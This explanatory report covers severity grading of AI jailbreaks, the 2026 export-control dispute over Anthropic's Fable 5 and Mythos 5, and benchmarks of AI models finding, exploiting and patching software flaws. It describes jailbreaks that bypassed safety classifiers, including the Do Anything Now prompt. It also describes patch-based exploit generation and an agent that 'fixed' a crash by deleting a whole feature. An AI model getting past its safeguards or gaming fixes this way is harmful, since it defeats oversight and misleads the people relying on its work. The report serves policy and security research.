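# Severity Grading of AI Model Flaws and the Line Between Dangerous and Safe Models

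## What is being graded, and the June 2026 dispute that raised the question

Severity grading of AI model flaws is the attempt to rank how serious it is when someone finds a way around an AI model's protections. Security engineers have graded ordinary software flaws this way for years, but there was no agreed scale for AI models in June 2026. That month, the US government put export controls on two models from Anthropic because of a flaw that Anthropic called minor and officials called a threat to national security. AI companies and the government have been trying to agree on a scale since then, partly so that officials know when to step in. They find this hardest in cybersecurity, where finding flaws is what people in the field call a dual-use skill, because it takes much the same ability whether the finder means to fix the flaw or exploit it.

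### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if a customer can see a stranger's order by changing one digit in the page's address. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its glossary that a person can trigger a vulnerability by accident as well as on purpose. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as a program that collects the home address of everyone who has bought from the shop. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a check that the person asking for an order is the person who placed it.

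A model is a trained AI system that turns a request into an answer, such as the one behind a chatbot. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. When a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb, the safeguard is its training to refuse such requests. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

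A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Users of the first ChatGPT shared a text called "Do Anything Now", and when they added it to a question the model would normally refuse, the model answered. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls that jailbreak universal because it worked on almost any forbidden subject, from hacking to chemical weapons. A non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts.

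### What a grade can describe

A severity grade can describe the flaw in the safeguards, meaning how reliably a jailbreak works and on how many kinds of request. It can describe the model's capability, or what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Or it can describe the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its safeguards, who has access, who monitors for misuse and how fast the company can fix a flaw.

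How badly a model's safeguards fail, how capable the model is, and how much harm results are separate questions. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a model too weak to hack anything does almost no harm. A model with formidable hacking skill may have safeguards that nobody has broken, so there is a lot of capability to grade but no flaw. A bad jailbreak of a strong model may do little harm if the company notices it the same afternoon and closes the account. The two sides in the June 2026 dispute were often grading different things, which helps explain much of their argument.

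### From the release of Fable 5 to its return

Anthropic had been holding back its strongest models since April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of what it calls its Mythos-class models, only to organisations in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers found them. The programme began with 12 partners and then added about 40 more software companies, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

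On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Its launch post described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, described it to customers as "the same model without those safety classifiers". The classifiers in Fable 5 look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When they find one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In all the others, the company said, Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 therefore still had the hacking skill that had kept Mythos from the public, with classifiers restricting access to it.

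Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a paid bug hunt without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Hayum, drawing on the documentation that came with the model, writes that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer work in which the model takes many steps on its own. Anthropic responded to this risk with layered defences. It aimed to make any universal jailbreak slow and expensive to build, kept customers' traffic for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks, and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

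Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 in the days after the launch. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Accounts differ on how this came about. Sources close to Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised the matter on a call scheduled about something else, and that White House officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

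The next day, officials wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that they had misunderstood what the flaw was. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Politico's report on the calls, gives two conflicting accounts, both from anonymous sources. A senior White House official described the export controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to the company said that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down.

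At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a government licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or on its own staff. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

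An export control expert told Reuters that it was the first time the Commerce Department had used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a person who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model itself, and that the department has traditionally counted technology as released only when someone receives it.

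Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks seemed stuck. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build. On June 18, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the two sides were now working on a shared way to assess the severity of jailbreaks, which would guide government intervention in future cases. They planned to judge how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what the practical consequences were. By Politico's account, the talks reflected an acceptance that no model can be completely immune, which had been part of Anthropic's defence from the start and which means that someone has to decide which jailbreaks matter.

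The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. On June 30, the department lifted the remaining controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

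In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's first changes had not satisfied the National Security Agency or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and that the company had to go further. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since a safeguard can be the best in the industry and still fall short of what an agency wants.

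Lutnick attached conditions to the decision. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and that the department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. Meanwhile, Anthropic was drafting grading criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and in July it proposed a five-level scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity.

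### Two accounts of the same bypass

The results of the bypass are largely undisputed. Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. People disagreed about how much this mattered.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had reacted to "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which they had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that defenders do such work every day. It argued that if every company had to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a finding like this, no new models would be released. In a later account, Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case, meaning a task that is unlikely to be dangerous but that the safeguards block out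 of caution. Only then did it mention the exploit code. Code that demonstrates an exploit is a step closer to an attack than a list of flaws, so omitting it on June 12 made the finding look milder than it was. However, Anthropic added that every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained. Her opinion carries weight because most commentators had not seen the report, although it was Anthropic that chose to show it to her.

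The administration's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the former White House official for AI, and from officials who spoke anonymously. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported a way to bypass the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Several people on this side were angrier about Anthropic's attitude than about the flaw. One of them said there would have been no export controls if the company had paused access or started on a fix when officials first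 called.

Anthropic's account is far more detailed than the government's, and other researchers could in principle repeat its comparison with weaker models. But Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, since its main product was offline, and it ran the comparison itself. The government asked people to take its findings on trust. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary at the Commerce Department who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred the question of who had done the analysis to CAISI. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials. The public evidence about what the bypass let through favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

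That does not settle whether the order was reasonable, because officials seem to have had more than the bypass in mind. One of them told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat, since none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This official was judging the capability of the model. On that view, a way around Mythos's safeguards is alarming regardless of what has got through so far, even if a weaker model could have found the same bugs. Amodei was instead grading the flaw, and by his standard the safeguards had worked if nothing unique to Mythos had got out.

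The order itself fits a worry about capability and access better than a worry about one jailbreak. Even an accurate grade for Amazon's jailbreak would not have answered concerns about capability and access. The order covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass because Anthropic had deliberately removed them. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, as reported in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). White House officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, although an Anthropic spokesperson said that nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. The National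 Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing the Washington Post.

When officials lifted the controls, they approved each version as a deployed system. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could name the organisations that would use it. Fable 5 came back with a better classifier and a set of promises from Anthropic, which announced no reduction in the model's underlying skill.

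### The defenders' objection

Many security specialists thought the government had made the country less safe. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed by June 14, and nearly 150 by June 16. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Fortune, 2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research at all (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). People in the same party or profession disagreed about the order. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and said he agreed with the administration, according to a review by the law firm Steptoe.

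In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. It had not published the text by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Whatever the framework contains, the signatories' complaint applies to any scale that measures danger by what a model can do with a vulnerability. A bank's security team and a thief both want a model that can find a vulnerability in the bank's software and show that it is real. This raises the question of whether any grade can determine when a model is too dangerous to offer, if the grade measures a skill that defenders also need.

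## How far attack and defence draw on the same skills

Defenders and attackers do the same work until they have found a flaw and shown that it is real. A model that gets better at this work helps both, and how much each gains depends on the later steps and on which side is faster.

### One vulnerability from both sides

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a set of security tests for AI agents, which are models that take many steps with software tools. It describes a vulnerability in Lunary, a commercial platform for software developers, that let one customer delete another customer's project. To find a flaw like this, a person reads the code and picks out the parts that handle requests from outsiders, because a mistake there can do the most harm. The line that deletes a project looks suspect because it runs without checking who is asking. The person then confirms the flaw on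 a test copy by logging in as one customer and deleting a project that belongs to another. Anything that demonstrates a flaw in this way, whether a short program or a malformed file, is called a proof of concept. The last step is to find the cause, in this case a missing comparison between the user's organisation and the project's.

AI agents work in much the same order. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model first ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins may get a 5. The model then reads the most promising files, guesses at flaws, runs the program to test each guess and writes a report with a proof of concept. A fresh copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the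 flaw is real and worth pursuing.

From here the defender adds the missing comparison, checks that customers can still delete their own projects but nobody else's, and searches the rest of the code for the same mistake. The corrected version then has to reach everyone who runs the software. The attacker instead turns the proof of concept into an exploit. For Lunary this takes almost no extra effort, because the demonstration already destroys someone's data. For a web browser it can take an expert weeks, because the proof of concept usually only crashes the program. To gain control, the attacker still has to get past several layers of protection, often by combining flaws.

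An attack takes more than a working exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Intruders who want to stay also need persistence, meaning access that survives a restart or a changed password. Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to look for the steps in the chain that slow attackers down and where a model would help them most.

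| Step | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and suspect a flaw | Needs it | Needs it |
| Confirm the flaw with a proof of concept | Needs it | Needs it |
| Find the underlying cause | Needs it for a complete fix | Can often do without it |
| Build an exploit | Uses it to judge which flaws are urgent | Needs it |
| Write and test a patch | Needs it | Has no use for it |
| Get the patch installed everywhere | Needs it | Profits from delay |
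| Choose a target and gain access | Only in tests of its own systems | Needs it |
| Conceal the intrusion and persist | Only in rehearsals | Needs it for a lasting intrusion |

Exploit building causes the most argument, because defenders do it too. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. They write that they might have assumed from the code alone that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. When Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, they saw that the protection did not apply there. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tried the model on their own software and found that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

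In the June 2026 dispute, Fable 5 produced a list of vulnerabilities and one piece of exploit code. Attackers and defenders both need to carry out in full the steps that produced the list, but their needs begin to differ at the step that produced the exploit code.

### Whether the skill comes from general ability

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues write that the model's hacking skill emerged from general gains in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the gains that make a model better at patching vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them.

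Mythos Preview did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, in two experiments on exploiting software. In the first, the researchers asked each model to write exploits for vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. In the second, the researchers had the models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects through some 7,000 entry points, and graded the worst result on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs.

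These numbers establish the jump, but outsiders cannot inspect the training, so they have only Anthropic's word for what caused it. A model trained on public code is also trained on bug reports, patches and write-ups of old attacks, so even general training includes plenty of security material. Developers can also train the same skill deliberately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

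Models also acquired these skills at different times. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore looked at finding and exploiting separately. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

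Epoch could not tell how large the advance in finding flaws was. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, so defenders may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and found only one minor flaw, apparently because earlier AI scanners had already found most of them.

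If Epoch is right, the leap came mostly in exploit building, which attackers need more than defenders do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in its own tests was also that the model could build the pieces of an exploit and join them into a complete attack. Later models can both find vulnerabilities and build exploits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, suggested fixes, and built 948 working exploits for Linux, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

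If cyber skill grows out of general skill, models that do well on coding tests should also do well on security tests. Many people in the field assume this, but the published evidence is indirect. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found that most rank models in a similar order. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 means identical rankings. However, the categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for cybersecurity. Correlations also tend to be high when benchmark results span several years, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything.

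Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against comparing the growth of its cyber index with that of its general capability index, because the method rescales every specialised index to the level of the general one. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by the model evaluation company Irregular, mentions the argument that coding and cyber skill are highly correlated, but limits its own list to skills found only in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum even gives SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software bugs, as an example of a cyber benchmark, which shows how widely the industry accepts the link but does not measure it.

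### Scores for finding, exploiting and patching

A more direct check is to have the same models find, exploit and patch flaws, as Zhang and colleagues did in May 2025. They tested eight agents on 25 real software systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards, allowing up to three attempts at each task. The agents got only the code for finding tasks, but also got details of the flaw for exploiting and patching. The best scores were 12.5 percent for finding, 67.5 percent for exploiting and 90 percent for patching.

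Zhang and colleagues found that the AI companies' own coding agents patched far more vulnerabilities than they exploited. Much of this gap seems to have come from the tools around the model. OpenAI's o3 patched 90 percent and exploited 47.5 percent when it ran inside the company's coding program, but patched 35 percent and exploited 37.5 percent inside the researchers' own simpler program. The test also had only forty vulnerabilities, so a difference of one or two tasks moves a score by several points.

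*CyberGym* (2025) tests, on a larger scale, a single step that attack and defence share. An agent gets a written description of one of 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects and has to produce a proof of concept. Opus 4.6 scored 74 percent in Epoch's tally, and GLM-5.3 reached 84.5 percent in August 2026, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch considers the benchmark nearly saturated, and errors in the tasks make scores close to 100 percent impossible. *CyberGym* does not test patching, so it cannot show whether a model good at triggering flaws is also good at removing them.

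*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) added the defender's task of patching, using 920 flaws in 139 projects. In the easier version of the test, the agent gets a proof of concept and a crash log, and only has to write a patch. In the harder version, it gets only the code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it. A patch passes if the crash disappears and the developers' own tests still succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82 percent of the easier tasks but only 19 percent of the harder ones. The newer GPT-5.4 passed 87 percent and 66 percent. The comparison is rough because the set of tasks grew from 615 to 920 between the two evaluations, but the newer model was much better at finding and triggering flaws, while there was little room left to improve at patching known ones.

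Once GPT-5.4 had triggered a flaw, it produced a passing patch about 97 percent of the time. The hard part for defenders was therefore triggering the flaw, which attackers also have to do. A test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, gave a similar result. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the original test covered 120 vulnerabilities, and its designers concluded that agents struggled mainly with finding them, more than with fixing or exploiting them.

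A patch can pass such tests and still be a bad patch. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. To check each patch, they generated further inputs that set off the same flaw, along with harmless inputs to see whether the program still gave the right answers. The top three agents stopped the original crash more than 97 percent of the time, but solved only 57 to 59 percent of the tasks once all the checks counted.

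The most common mistake was to add a check where the program crashed without fixing the cause. One agent stopped a crash by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Attackers can often skip finding the cause, and in these results defenders lose much of their apparent lead at that step. Shen and colleagues also gave the agents a proof of concept to start from, an advantage that real defenders may lack.

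Shen and colleagues also ran the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatically finding and repairing vulnerabilities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised the contest and held the final in 2025. Security experts wrote 63 artificial vulnerabilities for it by hand, so that a model could not succeed by remembering a published fix. The leading teams built elaborate systems around the language models of the time, with separate parts for different tasks.

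A year later, those systems had fallen behind a general coding agent. OpenAI's agent solved 59 percent of the *PatchBench* tasks using GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same model, Trail of Bits' Buttercup solved 43 percent and Theori's RoboDuck 30 percent. Team Atlanta's Atlantis solved 48 percent, with two strong models and up to four times the budget. Some failures had simple causes, such as RoboDuck stopping when a patch would not apply. But the teams had also designed fixed procedures to help weaker models plan, and Shen and colleagues think these now hinder stronger ones. At least for patching, this fits Anthropic's claim about general ability better than any correlation does, because a better all-round coding model made the specialised machinery unnecessary.

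The newest test, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), requires agents to both find and repair vulnerabilities. The researchers planted 185 kinds of vulnerability in real open-source projects. They told the agents what each system does and what it must withstand, but not what was wrong or how many places needed fixing. A repair passes only if the exploits fail and the software still works. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 67 percent on a single attempt and 79 percent with four attempts. Twenty of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent.

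| Task | Earlier score | Later score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write exploits for Firefox flaws | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Trigger a flaw from a description | Opus 4.6: 74% | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Epoch AI; Axios |
| Patch a flaw, given the crash | Opus 4.5: 82.3% | GPT-5.4: 87.1% | Shi and colleagues |
| Find, trigger and patch a flaw | Opus 4.5: 19.2% | GPT-5.4: 65.9% | Shi and colleagues |
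| Write a patch that passes strict checks | GPT-5: 42.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 58.2% | Shen and colleagues |

GLM-5.3 scored 42 percent on single attempts in *CWE-bench*, the lowest of the eleven agents. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it leads the models that anyone can download on Epoch's cyber index, and that index mostly measures exploit building. The coding program around it does not seem to explain the gap, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58 percent in the same program. *CWE-bench* covers many kinds of flaw beyond the memory errors that dominate exploit tests, and GLM-5.3 may be weaker on those. Whatever the reason, the skills for attack and repair overlap heavily, but a high score for attack does not guarantee a high score for repair.

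Safeguards also lower defenders' scores. *CWE-bench* counts a task as a failure if a safety filter blocks it. In *BountyBench*, o3 refused 14 percent of the time inside OpenAI's coding program and under 1 percent inside the researchers' own, where they told it that the work was for a legitimate bug hunt.

### What attackers learn from a published patch

A patch that fixes a flaw also shows where the flaw was, so attackers can use the defender's work against people who haven't installed the patch. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues described a way to automate this, called automatic patch-based exploit generation. A computer compares the old and new versions of a program to find the change, which is often an added check that rejects dangerous input. It then searches for an input that fails the new check, since such an input is a good candidate for an attack on the old version, which lacks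 the check.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox's source code is public, and fixes appear in it before the new version reaches users. Mozilla describes these fixes in the code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). This hides the flaws only as long as few people have the skill to recognise a security fix by reading the code itself.

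The need for that expertise used to slow attackers down. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of the delay remains by giving 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine to Mythos Preview. It triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour and all 8 within about 12 hours. The fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before users received them.

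The researchers then repeated the test on 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview used 8 of them to take full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an exploit, and the model triggered 13 of those. Even a professional grade for an ordinary software flaw can become outdated if it is based on what human attackers find difficult.

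These were laboratory results, and the Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, outside the browser and its other protections. Four months later, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported attacks on the whole browser. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model built attacks on all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

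Each attack took GLM-5.3 12 to 48 hours, according to the Russian-language report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each also relied on a further, unpublished flaw, so the patches alone were not enough. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and Z.ai cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have.

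### Whether equal skill brings equal benefit

Better models could shift the balance between attack and defence even though both draw on the same skills, because the two sides use those skills under different conditions. Defenders own the code and can search it before anyone else sees it. Attackers can choose when and where to strike, and may need to succeed only once.

Defenders' clearest gains have come from early access to models. A search with Opus 4.6 led Mozilla to fix 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and a search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to similar models.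 The curl result suggests that an attacker who searches the same code later should find less, though few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs into software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to protect important code. The comparison is weak because a fuzzer only finds the crash and an expert must still turn it into an exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can do that work as well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the prediction, since it sells the tools that defenders would use. Its researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

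Repair is also becoming cheap. In *CWE-bench*, an attempt cost $1.85 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures can't be fairly compared with the $1,000 or $2,000 for an exploit, because the tasks differ too much in difficulty. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings.

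The argument that attackers have the advantage starts with how many mistakes each side can make and still succeed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file-sharing server with a flaw that lets outsiders read files beyond the shared folder. An attacker needs only one faulty piece of code, while the defender has to find and fix every one without turning off downloads, which the server exists to provide.

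Attackers can also check their results more easily than defenders can. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, explains that an exploit gives someone an ability they should not have, so an attacker can test it by running it and seeing whether they gain that ability. An attacker can leave a model to make hundreds of attempts and keep whichever one works. A defender who does the same with patches gets many that stop the known attack but leave the flaw in place. In *PatchBench*, Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7 percent of those from Atlantis and from OpenAI's agent did not fully remove the cause. Better automatic checks would narrow this gap, but the strictest ones compare a patch with a correct version of the program, which a defender facing a new flaw does not have.

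Fixing software and installing the fix also take time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because people checked the most serious reports before sending them on, so as not to overwhelm the maintainers. Installing patches adds further delay. Xiao and colleagues count Microsoft's automatic service for organisations as fast, but they write that a patch typically takes seven days to go out to 90 percent of enrolled computers, and a forced restart comes only on day 11.

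The length of the defenders' head start therefore matters, and outside measurements put it at about half a year or less. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Flaws that defenders have found but not fixed by the time open-weight models catch up are exposed to anyone who can run those models.

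Half a year is a long time for a browser that updates itself, but short for industrial control systems and medical devices. Xiao and colleagues single these out because many of them have fixed maintenance windows or depend on a supplier for every update. Carlini and colleagues add that some protections work mainly by making an attack tedious, and that models will weaken these protections because tedium does not deter them. Rewriting critical code in languages that rule out most memory errors would remove many flaws at once, but owners of old equipment can seldom do that. A model that makes Firefox safer can therefore also leave a hospital's older machines easier to attack.

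## Attempts to remove offensive skill from a model and keep the defensive skill

If developers could remove a model's ability to build exploits but keep its ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, they could offer the model far more freely. A jailbreak would matter less because the model would have less dangerous skill to expose. Nobody has shown such a separation in a strong model. Researchers have removed much knowledge about hacking from models, but they have mostly measured the loss with quizzes and text prediction, which are poor guides to whether a model can attack or repair real software.

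### How the methods work

The most direct method is data filtering, in which the developer removes material on hacking from the training text before training the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to filter a model's training text for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, rather than hacking. The model was ten times more robust to hostile retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training.

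Filtering training data is expensive because a developer who wants several versions of a model with different subjects removed has to train each one from the start. Harmful passages also turn up in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents loses good material. Filters also miss some harmful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn from so few examples that a little mislabelled text could give them a dangerous skill.

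Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it further to degrade chosen knowledge. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced both a standard test for this, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and a method called RMU. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. RMU works on a model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents a piece of text at one layer of the network. It trains the model to make this quantity small:

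‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state during unlearning and h₀ is its value before unlearning. The first term pushes the hidden state for hazardous text towards a random direction u, scaled by c, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term keeps the hidden state for ordinary text near its original value, and α sets the weight of this term. RMU can therefore disrupt access to knowledge without erasing it everywhere in the network.

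The third method confines knowledge of a subject to parts of the network that the developer can switch off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer before training starts. In their main experiment, a batch of cybersecurity text always updates the cybersecurity module but updates the shared network only half the time. After training, the developer can switch the module off for one customer and leave it on for another.

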